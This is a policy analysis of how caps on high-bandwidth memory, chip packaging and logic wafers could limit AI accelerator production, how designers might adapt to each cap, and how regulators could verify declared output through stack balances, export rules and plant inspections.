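Processing speed usually limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits text generation because the chip has to reread the model's weights for every token. The chip uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition, and a 16-bit weight is two bytes, so each request needs about one operation per byte read.

An H100 can do 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. It would therefore have to answer about 295 requests at once before arithmetic became the limit. For Rubin the number is about 182, and for the H20 it is 37. With fewer requests than that, some of the chip's arithmetic speed goes unused. (This ignores the working notes that the model keeps on each request, called the KV cache, which the chip also has to read.)

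This explains how the H20 can run models 20 percent faster than the H100, as the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reports, despite its slow processor. The H20 also has 20 percent more memory, so the two chips generate text equally fast per gigabyte, even though the H100 is eight times as fast at arithmetic.

The amount of memory matters too. Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, takes up about 70 GB at eight bits per weight. That leaves an H100 only 10 GB for the KV cache, which limits how many requests it can handle together. Khan and colleagues cite Nvidia's claim that the H200, with its larger memory, can run such models up to twice as fast.

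A cap on HBM would therefore hurt text generation most, and a cap on logic wafers would hurt training most. A packaging cap would fall in between, because dies and memory both take up room on the interposer. An HBM cap is awkward for a treaty aimed mainly at training, such as the one Scher and colleagues drafted, because designers could respond by making chips better suited to training.

However, the two uses are less separate than they used to be. The Institute for Progress points out that developers now use text generation both to make training data and in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task. An HBM cap would slow that part of training too.

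### How designers would respond

Under a cap on gigabytes, a designer would put less memory beside each processor. Google already varies the ratio of memory to speed to suit the work. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists 216 GB and a 4-bit speed of 12,600 TFLOP/s for the TPU 8t, which is built for training. The TPU 8i, built for running models, has 288 GB and 10,100 TFLOP/s. The training chip has 66 percent more speed per gigabyte.

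The TPU 8i also carries 384 MB of fast on-chip memory, three times as much as the 8t, so that more of the KV cache stays out of HBM. This is little compared with the chip's 288 GB of HBM, but designers would have a reason to add more because on-chip memory would not count against an HBM cap. Users could also store weights in four bits instead of eight, which halves the memory they need. Khan and colleagues note that the H200 can do this even though it cannot do 4-bit arithmetic.

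Designers already have a strong financial reason to use less memory, but so far they have mostly added more. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of accelerator component costs rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. Customers evidently value memory enough to pay for it. But prices have risen since then. TrendForce reported in August 2026 that HBM4 could cost some buyers $35 to $36 per gigabyte. At that price, 288 GB costs about $10,000, compared with $4,300 at the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI assumes for the previous generation. If designers start cutting memory in 2027, regulators will learn how designers might behave under a cap.

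Chipmakers could cut the memory on each chip, at least for training. According to Khan and colleagues, most of the frontier models recently published as of December 2025 had been trained on Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, so 80 to 141 GB per chip was enough. A faster chip with so little memory might spend more time waiting for data from neighbouring chips. It could keep its memory bandwidth, though, because the HBM4 standard allows short stacks of 12 GB. Eight of them would give Rubin 96 GB, a third of its present memory, at the same 22 TB/s.

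A cap on interposer area would create a weaker incentive to cut memory. Cutting the B200 from eight stacks to four would reduce the combined area of its dies and stacks by only about 19 percent. Taller stacks would use no extra area, so an area cap would favour them.

If the law counted packages, designers would fit more into each one. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes a planned TPU 8i Max with double the computing power and HBM bandwidth of the TPU 8i. If Google builds it as a single package, it would count the same as the TPU 8i. A cap on logic wafers would instead encourage better yields and designs like the H200, which get more use from each die by adding memory.

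These changes could come quickly. The United States tightened its export limits in October 2023. Three weeks later, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia had samples of the H20 and two other new chips and would start mass production within a month. Nvidia could move that fast because it was adapting existing designs. Designing a new die takes much longer, but a chipmaker can change the memory beside an existing die, as Nvidia did with the H200.

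### A cap at the 2025 level

Suppose a government had capped HBM for accelerators at the amount the four big designers used in 2025, which Epoch AI values at $31.5 billion. To convert that into gigabytes, Epoch AI's price assumptions can be used, which are $14 to $17 per gigabyte for HBM3E, most likely about $15, and $12 to $15 for the older HBM2E. If all the memory was HBM3E at $15, the total was 2.1 billion GB. The full range of HBM3E prices gives 1.85 to 2.25 billion GB.

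The older generations make little difference. If a fifth of the money went on memory at $13.50 per gigabyte, the total would be about 2.15 billion GB.

The next table shows what chipmakers could build with 2.1 billion GB of high-bandwidth memory, ignoring packaging losses. The last column converts each total into the number of H100s with the same combined 16-bit speed.

| Accelerator | GB each | Number | Equivalent in H100s |
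|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 96 | 21.9 million | 3.3 million |
| B300 | 288 | 7.3 million | 16.6 million |
| H100 | 80 | 26.3 million | 26.3 million |
| Rubin | 288 | 7.3 million | 29.5 million |
| Trillium | 32 | 65.6 million | 60.9 million |
| Rubin with 96 GB (hypothetical) | 96 | 21.9 million | 88.5 million |

Moving from the B300 to Rubin would raise computing power by 78 percent with the cap unchanged. Moving to a Rubin with 96 GB of memory would raise it more than fivefold.

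The supply of other parts might not prevent this. At a die yield of 60 percent, 21.9 million Rubins would need about 1.2 million 3 nm wafers. TSMC had reached 175,000 of these wafers a month by June 2026, so the Rubins would take nearly 60 percent of a year's output at that rate, which is about the share AI was expected to take anyway. Packaging would be harder to supply. The chips would need 1.4 million CoWoS wafers with the smaller interposer or 3.1 million with the larger one, and the capacity expected by the end of 2026 is 130,000 a month, or 1.56 million a year.

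Capping the other stages at their 2025 levels would give these results. The logic row assumes that 60 percent of dies work, and the interposer row assumes that every CoWoS wafer in 2025 carried 16 interposers the size of a B300's.

| Cap | B300s | Rubins | Change in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 billion GB of HBM | 7.3 million | 7.3 million | +78% |
| 560,000 CoWoS wafers | 9.0 million | 3.9–9.0 million | −22% to +78% |
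| 25,400 m² of interposer | 9.0 million | 5.4–9.0 million | +7% to +78% |
| 383,000 logic wafers | 7.4 million | 6.8 million | +64% |

For chips as Nvidia builds them, a cap loosens by a similar amount at all three stages, unless Rubin has the larger interposer. A cap on HBM loosens much more than the others only if designers cut the memory per chip. A cap on logic wafers would allow only 6.8 million Rubins whether each had 288 GB or 96 GB.

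The cap's baseline year matters as much as its unit. A CoWoS cap at the 2025 level would allow only 36 percent of a year's output at 130,000 wafers a month. That would already be a very deep cut by the end of 2026, so governments would face pressure to pick a later year.

### Keeping the cap from loosening

A regulator could weight each unit, most simply by giving each new generation of HBM a higher weight. Memory makers could apply these weights without knowing which accelerator a stack is for. But the H200, B200 and B300 all use HBM3E, and their computing speeds range from 7.0 to 11.7 TFLOP/s per gigabyte of memory. Weights by generation would not reflect that difference or any cut in memory per processor.

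A minimum charge would deal with memory cuts more directly:

charged GB = the larger of the actual GB and (speed in TFLOP/s ÷ 12.5)

The 12.5 figure is roughly the H100's speed per gigabyte. An H100 would count as 80 GB and a B300 as 288 GB. Rubin would count as 320 GB however little memory it had, so cutting its memory to 96 GB would not lower its count. Under the 2.1 billion GB cap, total computing power could not exceed that of about 26.5 million H100s.

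Memory makers could not apply this rule, because the charge depends on the processor. Inspectors would have to apply it at the packaging plant, where processor and memory are joined, and somebody would have to test the speed of each new accelerator. The test would also have to measure the die's full speed. Otherwise a company could sell slowed chips like the H20 and let buyers unlock them later. A cap with weights this exact is close to a direct cap on computing power, with the memory count as a cross-check.

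Scheduled tightening would need fewer measurements. The regulator would reduce the cap as chips improve:

new cap = old cap × old speed per unit ÷ new speed per unit

If Rubin replaced the B300 completely, the HBM cap would fall from 2.1 billion GB to about 1.2 billion GB based on 16-bit speeds, or to 0.54 billion GB based on 8-bit speeds. Setting the reductions years in advance would be risky. From the H100 in 2022 to Rubin in 2026, speed per gigabyte grew by about 3 percent a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 25 percent a year in 8-bit. A treaty signed in 2022 that lowered the cap by 3 percent a year would now allow far too much 8-bit computing power. Designers also had no legal reason to save memory during the period these trends cover.

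A yearly review based on the accelerators in production would be safer. Khan and colleagues note that Nvidia has moved from a new generation every two or three years to roughly one a year, so a less frequent review could miss a whole generation. Nvidia presented Rubin's specifications in January 2026, before its planned release in the second half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. A regulator could use such announcements to set a provisional rate, correct it after testing the finished chip, and subtract any excess from the next year's cap.

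Limiting two inputs at once would also reduce the gain from the easiest design change. With HBM alone capped, 96 GB Rubins would together provide as much computing power as 88.5 million H100s. Adding the 25,400 m² cap on interposer area would reduce that to between 22 and 36 million, because each chip would still use the same interposer area. Adding the logic wafer cap instead would reduce it to about 27 million.

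Limiting packaging can therefore achieve much of what a limit on logic wafers would, without having to separate AI wafers from phone wafers. A designer could shrink the package by using four taller memory stacks instead of eight short ones, and gain up to about a quarter more. Stacking processor dies vertically would remain a weak point.

The Institute for Progress similarly proposed adding memory bandwidth as a second measure in export controls, and updating the thresholds regularly, after the H20 exposed a gap in the limit on processing speed. For a production cap, combining gigabytes of memory with interposer area seems better, because inspectors can check both physically, whereas bandwidth depends partly on a speed rating.

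Two limits are less efficient for producers than one, because a producer that reaches one limit first can't use everything the other allows. A design that needs a lot of memory but little processing, for example, could reach the HBM limit while packaging capacity stood idle. Governments could let companies trade allowances, but trading memory for packaging at a fixed rate would bring back the problem the second limit was meant to solve. It would be safer to let companies trade allowances for the same input but not exchange one kind for the other.

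### Yearly output and the installed stock

A cap on production limits how fast computing power grows, but the total can still rise for years:

stock at year's end = stock at the start + new accelerators − retired accelerators

Khan and colleagues find that developers have used recent generations of chips to train frontier models for about four years. The four big designers spent $12.1 billion on HBM in 2024 and $31.5 billion in 2025, so the stock of chips at the end of 2025 was worth about 1.4 years of 2025 output, ignoring earlier chips and changes in price. If a cap had held output at the 2025 level from January 2026, the stock would reach four years' worth by the end of 2028, nearly three times as much. If all the chips made in 2027 and 2028 were Rubins instead of B300s, the stock's computing power would quadruple.

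If chips last four years, average yearly output would have to fall to about 35 percent of the 2025 level to keep the stock at its end-2025 size. The cut would have to be deeper if chips stayed in use longer. Many will keep running models after they stop being useful for frontier training, and owners could keep them longer once a cap made new ones scarce. A government that wanted to hold total computing power steady would therefore need a register of existing accelerators, to base each year's production limit on how many chips had actually gone out of use.

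## Checking declared output

The best way to check a cap on packaging or memory is to follow HBM stacks from the memory maker to the finished accelerator. Each stack passes from one company to another, so both keep records of it. A material balance compares the number of stacks that entered a site with the total that left, remain there or were thrown away. Nuclear inspectors use the same method for uranium and plutonium.

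### A balance of memory stacks

The regulator would need declarations at four points:

1. Each memory maker reports how many stacks passed the final test and how many it shipped to each packaging site.
2. Each packaging site reports how many stacks it received. The difference should equal the number in transit.
3. The site reports its finished packages by design, and the regulator multiplies each total by the number of stacks in that design.
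4. The site reports the stacks in failed packages and the stacks it still holds, including those on the line.

The check is then a subtraction:

unexplained stacks = opening stock + stacks received − stacks in finished packages − stacks in scrap − closing stock

For example, a hypothetical plant makes accelerators with eight memory stacks each. In one quarter, memory makers ship it a million stacks, and 20,000 of them are still in transit when the quarter ends.

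| Entry | Stacks |
|---|---|
| In stock at the start | 100,000 |
| Received | 980,000 |
| **Total to explain** | **1,080,000** |
| In 114,000 finished packages | 912,000 |
| In 6,000 failed packages | 48,000 |
| In stock or on the line at the end | 120,000 |
| **Unexplained** | **0** |

If the plant made another 1,000 accelerators and left them out of its declaration, 8,000 stacks would be unaccounted for. It could hide the gap by claiming to have received 8,000 fewer stacks, but its figures would then no longer match the memory makers' unless one of them understated its deliveries by the same amount.

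Comparing memory makers' shipping records with packaging sites' records also helps to find undeclared plants. A secret packaging line needs memory, so a memory maker's accurate records would show stacks going to an unknown address. A secret memory plant would be revealed if a site's packages contained more stacks than its recorded deliveries.

The protection is weaker when one company both makes HBM and packages chips, as Samsung does. No second firm would hold records of the stacks that Samsung used itself, so inspectors would have to count them in person.

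Inspectors should count the stock at every site on the same day, or a company could move stacks between warehouses and have them counted twice.

### How a false yield hides output

The balance in the example can come to zero even if the plant is cheating. Suppose 98 percent of its packages work, not the declared 95 percent. Of the 120,000 packages it started, 117,600 pass and 2,400 fail. If the plant still declares 114,000 good packages and 6,000 failures, every number in the table stays the same, and it can secretly sell the 3,600 working packages it declared as failures.

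The amount that a plant can hide this way is:

hidden output ÷ declared output = (true yield − declared yield) ÷ declared yield

In the example this is 3.2 percent. It could be much more for a new process whose yield outsiders do not know. Epoch AI estimates the yield of CoWoS-L at 65 to 95 percent. A plant that declared a yield of 65 percent while achieving 95 percent could hide extra output equal to 46 percent of what it declared.

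Inspectors can close this gap by counting the scrap. The plant would have to keep its failed packages until an inspector had seen them. In the example, it would have only 2,400 of the 6,000 it had declared. If it made up the shortfall with dummies, they would be 60 percent of the pile, and an inspector who X-rayed five packages at random would find at least one dummy 99 percent of the time.

A more careful cheater would build the dummies from stacks that had failed at the memory maker, so inspectors also have to account for failed stacks. Memory makers could also declare good stacks as failures. If a company's yield rose from 60 to 80 percent, as Samsung's reportedly did for HBM4, it could keep reporting 60 percent and hide extra stacks equal to a third of its declared output.

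The balance should therefore start with the base dies, before the final test. The number a memory maker receives should equal the total of its good stacks, failed stacks and remaining stock. TSMC's deliveries could confirm that number for SK Hynix's HBM4, but Samsung would again be harder to check if it made its own base dies.

### License Exception HBM

A US export rule already requires a simple version of this balance. *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in December 2024, lets companies send some older memory to China for packaging without a licence. The exception requires the designer of the finished chip to buy the memory directly and the exporter to ship it straight to the packaging site. Sales to distributors do not qualify.

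The check depends on who owns the packaging site. A company based in the United States or a listed partner country only has to confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the result to the named designer. Any other site has to return the finished packages to the exporter, which confirms that they contain as many stacks as it shipped. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024), a notice about US export filings, explains that the return lets the exporter confirm that nobody has diverted the memory.

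A gap of more than 1 percent is a "Red Flag". The exporter may not pass the finished packages on to the designer, or send more memory to that designer or packaging site, until it resolves the gap. If it cannot, it has 60 days from finding the gap to tell BIS the quantities, the companies involved and what it has done about the problem.

The rule has no provision for scrap. It compares the stacks sent with the stacks in finished packages, but even a mature CoWoS-S line loses 1 to 5 percent of its packages. Ordinary losses would therefore raise a red flag in most shipments, and the exporter would have to judge whether the packaging company's explanation was good enough. Under a cap, scrap would need to be a separate entry that inspectors can check.

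One percent is also a lot across the whole industry. The 2.1 billion GB of HBM that the four big designers used in 2025 equals about 58 million stacks of 36 GB. One percent of that is 580,000 stacks, enough for 73,000 B300s. A regulator could catch smaller diversions by adding up the gaps over several quarters, because honest miscounts mostly cancel out while diverted stacks always leave a gap in the same direction.

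The exception's text was unchanged in the BIS rules in force on 7 December 2025. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone has used it, which is not very surprising because its limit on bandwidth density rules out nearly everything newer than HBM2. Some companies have another legal route, a temporary general licence that BIS (2024) set to expire on 31 December 2026.

US export filings use the code C71 for the exception, so the government should know how often companies have claimed it for shipments from the United States. But memory that goes straight from South Korea to China does not need a US filing. The exception is useful as a draft of a counting rule, but there is no public record of how well it works.

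### The foundry rule

A second US rule uses packaging companies as witnesses. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry rule, presumes that any logic chip made on a 16/14 nm process or better is a restricted AI chip. A foundry or outside packaging company that wants to export the chip without meeting the requirements for AI chips has to overcome that presumption in one of three ways:

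- The chip's designer is on a list of approved companies, or qualifies temporarily because of where it is based and what it agrees to report.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies, which include ASE, Amkor and Samsung, makes the same attestation.

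If the package contains no HBM, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The packaging company therefore has to say whether the package contains HBM.

BIS moved the check to this stage because it found that foundries could not rely on their customers' descriptions. A foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and even if analysis is allowed, the chip's speed can be hard to work out from the file. A customer could also order dies that are each below the limit, then have another company combine them in one package.

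Under the rule, the transistor count is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors that its process can fit on a square millimetre. For example, at 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a 200 mm² die has 20 billion and is below the limit, but two of them in one package have 40 billion and are above it. The packaging company needs to know only the process and the size of the dies, so it can make the estimate without seeing the design.

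The same arrangement could support a production cap. Packaging is the first step at which one company handles both the processor and its memory, and reporting the number of stacks as well as their presence would take little extra work. Foundries must already send BIS quarterly reports on designers with the temporary status, including product names and quantities sold.

However, the rule exempts the companies that matter most for a cap. Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent Alphabet and Amazon are approved designers, so their chips need neither the attestation nor the quarterly reports. The rule is meant to catch unknown customers who lie about what they are ordering, whereas a cap would have to count every company's output, including that of well-known, approved designers.

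The attestations also depend on trust. BIS chose the 24 packaging companies after reviewing public and government information, and it can ask for an on-site review of new applicants. But the rule does not provide for inspectors to count packages. Under a cap, packaging companies would have a stronger reason to lie, because an honest count would limit their sales.

The foundry rule's legal position is uncertain. The worldwide licence requirement behind it first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. BIS still treated the foundry rule as in force in April 2026, when its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026. In an August letter, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026)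 asked BIS to confirm that the foundry rule still applied, and noted that TSMC and other foundries seemed to be following it.

The letter also describes the case that led to the rule. TSMC made roughly $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, which passed the dies to Huawei. Although TSMC presumably knew exactly how many wafers it had made, it did not know what they were for, which is the main difficulty with a cap on logic wafers.

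### The H200 capacity condition

In January 2026 the United States began to consider licences for selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay any order from a US customer and that making the chips will not take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for US users.

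The other conditions are closer to what a cap would need. Sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of its sales for use in the United States, with both measured in total processing performance, so the limit is already in units of computing power. An independent US laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chips' speed, memory bandwidth and memory capacity. A cap that counted fast chips as having more memory than they contain would need the same kind of test.

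The capacity condition is harder to apply. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) points out that the rule gives no method for deciding whether a sale diverts capacity. Under the paper's proposed test, a sale diverts capacity if the chips for China and those for US customers need at least one of the same inputs, that input is scarce, and the US customers' chips would otherwise have used it.

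IFP found only weak public evidence that selling existing H200s would take chips from US customers, because sales of that generation had already fallen sharply. It found strong evidence that making new H200s would do so. Wafers, HBM and packaging were all in short supply, and in March Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity from the H200 to Rubin. An H200 has six memory stacks and a B200 has eight of the same kind, so IFP calculated that making 100,000 new H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s if no more memory was available. Those B200s would have 1.7 times as much total computing power as the 100,000 H200s.

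IFP also notes that the exporter cannot answer many of the questions. Nvidia knows its own orders and stocks, but not what TSMC or SK Hynix would do with the capacity if Nvidia cancelled an order. IFP suggests that BIS ask TSMC how much of its capacity it is using for each process and type of packaging, and ask memory makers whether they have committed their output for the next 12 months. A cap would face the same problem if only accelerator designers had to file declarations.

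A cap on gigabytes of HBM would make diversion simpler to assess, though, because H200s and B200s would draw on the same allowance. The memory in 100,000 H200s would be enough for about 73,000 B200s, which is close to IFP's figure. A regulator could calculate this from the declarations without guessing what TSMC would otherwise have done.

### What outsiders can detect

An analyst without access to anyone's records can estimate how much HBM the industry made and subtract what the known designers used. Epoch AI does this for each quarter. The share of HBM that it could not assign to Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon reached 36 percent (about $2.65 billion) in the last quarter of 2024, then fell to 15 percent (about $940 million) in the next.

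The timing matches reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before US controls took effect at the end of December. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that the remainder is not just statistical noise. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent about 7 million stacks to China in December, which Epoch AI values at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion.

However, this is less impressive as a detection test than it sounds. The remainder was between 32 and 36 percent throughout 2024, so even such a large shipment raised it by at most four percentage points. The fall afterwards was much clearer. An analyst with only the 2024 figures would have had little reason to suspect anything unusual in December.

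The remainder also mixes several things together. It includes purchases by smaller designers, memory that nobody had used yet, stocks at companies outside the model and any errors in Epoch AI's estimates. The main sources of error are:

- **Supply.** The estimate of total HBM output rests on one memory maker's revenue and market share, and both can be wrong.
- **Timing.** A delay of a few weeks between packaging and sale can move memory from one quarter to another.
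- **Product mix.** Companies report revenue for whole divisions, and different accelerators contain very different amounts of memory.
- **Inventories.** Nvidia reports the value of its stocks but not what is in them, and Epoch AI does not model stocks for Google or Amazon at all.

Inventories can greatly change the result. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026. Epoch AI assumes that HBM made up 30 to 70 percent of the raw materials for Nvidia's accelerators, and that Nvidia bought 70 percent of this memory in the last quarter of 2025. The two ends of the 30 to 70 percent range differ by about $800 million, or 7 percent of the world's HBM supply in that quarter, while the whole remainder was only about 3 percent.

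The roughly 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025 are another example. At $15 per gigabyte, they contained about $1.5 billion of memory. Epoch AI knew to include them only because Reuters had reported them. Without that report, the unexplained share for 2025 would have been about 14 percent instead of 10. Epoch AI also had to guess when Nvidia made the chips, and it puts 45 percent in the third quarter.

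Outside accounting is therefore too rough to enforce a cap. It might reveal a violation of 10 or 20 percent that lasted a year, though only some months later, and it would probably miss one of 3 percent. Epoch AI has more confidence in its yearly figures than in its quarterly ones.

It would work better as a check on declarations. Under a cap, companies would have to report their stocks by product, which would remove the largest guesses. Analysts could also divide a memory maker's HBM revenue by its declared gigabytes. If the company had sold 10 percent more than it declared and booked the income as HBM sales, the price per gigabyte would look 10 percent too high. The discrepancy would be hard to notice while prices are changing quickly, but to hide the sales better, the company would have to mislead its investors as well as the inspectors.

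### Inspections at packaging and memory plants

Two studies of AI treaties give some reason to think on-site inspection could fill the gap. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that with enough preparation, verification would be no harder than problems governments have already managed in nuclear arms control. That preparation includes developing secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing private information. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but that physical access can often replace them.

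At a memory plant, inspectors would count base dies as they arrive and stacks as they pass or fail the final test, and check the capacity of a few stacks. At a packaging plant, they would count the stacks that arrive and the packages that pass or fail, and X-ray a few passed and failed packages to confirm the number of stacks inside. Cameras and seals could cover idle lines between visits.

Inspectors have to count HBM stacks at the machines that handle them, because stacks are small enough to smuggle past guards at the gates. A bare HBM4 stack takes up about 94 mm³, so 10,000 of them, enough memory for 1,250 accelerators, have a volume of less than a litre. A serial number on each stack would help inspectors check that the same stack had left one site and arrived at the next, and that nobody had declared it twice.

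A matching count also does not prove that the memory will stay attached to its chip. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) says that some Taiwanese companies reportedly attached HBM loosely to very simple chips so that buyers could remove it. X-rays or a few destructive tests could reveal this, but only if inspectors check what the memory is attached to as well as how much there is.

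### The same work in a logic fab

Random checks show how much more work a cap on logic wafers would have required in 2025. If a certain share of the units declared as non-AI are really for accelerators, the chance that inspectors find at least one is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share with false labels)^number of checks

The next table assumes that producers want to raise AI output by 1 percent. It uses Epoch AI's figures for 2025 and the SemiAnalysis forecast that AI will take 86 percent of 3 nm wafers in 2027.

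| Stage | Share of non-AI units that need false labels | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 3–5 nm, 2025 | 0.11% | About 2,700 |
| 3 nm logic wafers, 2027 forecast | 6.1% | 48 |
| CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 6.7% | 44 |
| HBM, 2025 | 9.0% | 32 |

The difference is very large for 2025 but almost disappears for 3 nm wafers in 2027, if the forecast is right. It would remain for the 5 nm family, where AI's share is lower.

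Each check is also harder in a logic fab. A memory stack beside a processor is easy to see, but a wafer of AI chips looks much like a wafer of phone chips. To tell them apart, inspectors would need at least the size and layout of each die, and probably a reference image from the designer. This makes Barnett and colleagues' middling rating for inspections of working fabs seem reasonable.

Yield is also a bigger problem in a logic fab. Epoch AI's range for B200 dies is 40 to 70 percent, so a company that declared a yield of 40 percent and achieved 70 percent could hide extra dies equal to 75 percent of its declared output. Inspectors could count the failed dies, but each wafer has dozens, and they would have to test a sample to confirm that the failures were real.

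Trade secrecy matters at all three stages, but the secrets differ. Logic fabs have the most to protect, since an inspector might see unreleased designs and the settings of the most advanced machines. A packaging plant's main secret is its customers' orders. Memory makers would worry most about their yields, because customers who knew them could bargain for lower prices.

The balance requires counting both good and failed stacks, which unavoidably reveals the yield to whoever does the counting. But inspectors do not need to know why a stack failed, so they would not need access to the machines' settings. Publishing only industry totals would protect memory makers less than it protects packaging firms, because there are only three large memory makers and each could work out a lot about the other two.

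Inspections would probably cost little compared with the value of the chips. Grunewald and Akula describe BIS as heavily short of resources and support a request for a $303 million budget, 60 percent more than it has now. An inspectorate costing the full $303 million would equal about 0.6 percent of the $52.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates the four big designers spent on components in 2025.

Interruptions to production might cost companies more than the inspectors' salaries. Stopping a plant for one day each quarter to count stock would cut its output by about 1 percent. Under a binding cap, a packaging plant with idle lines could make up the lost day later, but a logic fab couldn't if it had filled its spare capacity with phone chips.

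## Accelerators and packaging lines that escape the count

A cap that covered only TSMC's CoWoS would have missed some high-end accelerators in 2025, when DIGITIMES expected about 8 percent of them to be made with similar processes at other companies. It could miss many more by 2028, when Google reportedly wants Intel to package more than three million TPUs. A cap on HBM would miss less, probably 1 to 3 percent of new AI computing power in 2026. But if that cap were tight, designers could switch to other kinds of memory and recover up to about half of the computing power they had lost.

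| What escapes | Examples | Which cap it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| HBM packages from other companies | Lines at ASE, Amkor, Intel and Samsung | TSMC's CoWoS |
| Dies on an interposer without HBM | No major accelerator yet | HBM |
| Processors with on-chip, graphics or phone memory | Cerebras, Groq 3, Nvidia workstation cards, Qualcomm AI200, Intel Crescent Island | Both CoWoS and HBM |
| Dies from another foundry or an older process | Groq 3 (Samsung, 4 nm), Nvidia A100 (7 nm) | TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm logic wafers |

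Groq 3 would escape all three caps if the cap on logic wafers covered only TSMC. The second row has no major example because chip designers use interposers mainly to connect HBM.

### Memory on the processor itself

The Californian company Cerebras makes each processor from an entire logic wafer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO*, its WSE-3 has 44 GB of SRAM, a fast memory built from the same transistors as the processor, and can read it at 21,000 TB/s. That is about 950 times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin, though the WSE-3 has less than a sixth as much memory.

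The newest Cerebras system, the CS-4, holds three improved versions of this wafer. Sacra reports that shipments began in the third quarter of 2026. Cerebras says the CS-4 runs GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with about 120 billion weights, at more than 4,400 tokens a second per user, up to 30 times as fast as GPU systems.

This speed requires a huge amount of silicon. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 GB at four bits per weight, so it would fill 12 WSE-3 wafers. Three B200s could hold the same model, and one logic wafer yields about 19 B200s. The Cerebras design therefore uses about 75 times as much logic silicon as B200s to store the model. SemiAnalysis long considered the design's weaknesses too serious to overcome, because buyers cared more about a system's total output than its speed for each user. It changed its mind when customers began paying extra for fast answers.

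Cerebras rates the CS-4 at 750 PFLOP/s, or 250 per wafer. A wafer of H100 dies, made on the same process family, provides about 62 PFLOP/s before losses. The Cerebras figure probably includes skipped calculations or is based on lower-precision arithmetic, so a regulator should not compare it directly with Nvidia's 16-bit speeds.

Training is harder without HBM because it needs more memory than running the finished model. A common method stores about 16 bytes for each weight, including the weight itself and running averages of past corrections. A model with 70 billion weights then needs about 1,120 GB, which would take the HBM of four Rubins or the SRAM of 26 WSE-3 wafers. Cerebras instead keeps the weights in separate memory cabinets and streams them through the wafer. It has trained models with tens of billions of weights on its machines, but there seems to be no public example of a frontier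 model trained without HBM.

Nvidia now sells a chip of this kind too. In December 2025 it paid the chip designer Groq $20 billion to license its technology and hire most of its engineers, according to SamMobile (2026). Samsung makes the resulting chip, Groq 3, on its 4 nm process. The Asia Business Daily's *Jensen Huang* (2026) reported in March that production had begun, and by August production was at full scale.

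Each Groq 3 has 500 MB of SRAM but reads it at 150 TB/s, according to Nvidia. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* gives the total SRAM in a 256-chip rack as 128 GB, less than half the memory of one Rubin. The rack has about as much bandwidth as 1,750 Rubins.

SamMobile reports that this system generated 3,400 tokens a second in a test with Gemma 4 31B (31 billion weights) and a context of 100,000 tokens, four times as fast as the alternatives. One Rubin could produce at most about 710 tokens a second for a single user if the weights take up 31 GB and the chip reads all of them for each token. GPU systems can go faster by dividing the weights among several chips.

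Nvidia designed Groq 3 to work alongside its Rubin GPUs. The GPUs process the prompt, and the Groq chips help generate the answer. ServeTheHome (2026) calls GPUs "so-so" at that second step. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would give Groq chips a quarter of the space in a data centre for programming work and fill the rest with Vera Rubin systems, according to Tiger Brokers' *Nvidia Confirms Groq Racks Will Go Live This Year*. The Groq chips would not count towards an HBM cap, but using them would free Rubin GPUs, which would count, to do other work, including training.

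### Graphics and phone memory

Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a workstation card, has 96 GB of GDDR7 graphics memory with a bandwidth of about 1.8 TB/s. Its 16-bit speed is roughly 500 TFLOP/s. Two of these cards therefore match an H100 in speed and bandwidth and have more than twice its memory, without using HBM or an interposer.

The workstation card exchanges data with other cards much more slowly than an H100 does, at about 128 GB/s over an ordinary computer connection compared with 900 GB/s. This matters little for generating text with a model that fits on one or two cards. But in a large training run, where thousands of chips constantly exchange results, the cards would spend much of their time waiting for data.

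A designer could add faster links, but graphics memory also takes up much more room than HBM. Matching the H100's memory bandwidth would take about 26 GDDR7 packages at 128 GB/s each. Those packages would cover 44 cm² of circuit board, while the H100's five HBM stacks cover 6 cm². Matching Rubin's bandwidth would take 172 packages. Designers who gave up HBM would probably have to build slower chips, and more of them.

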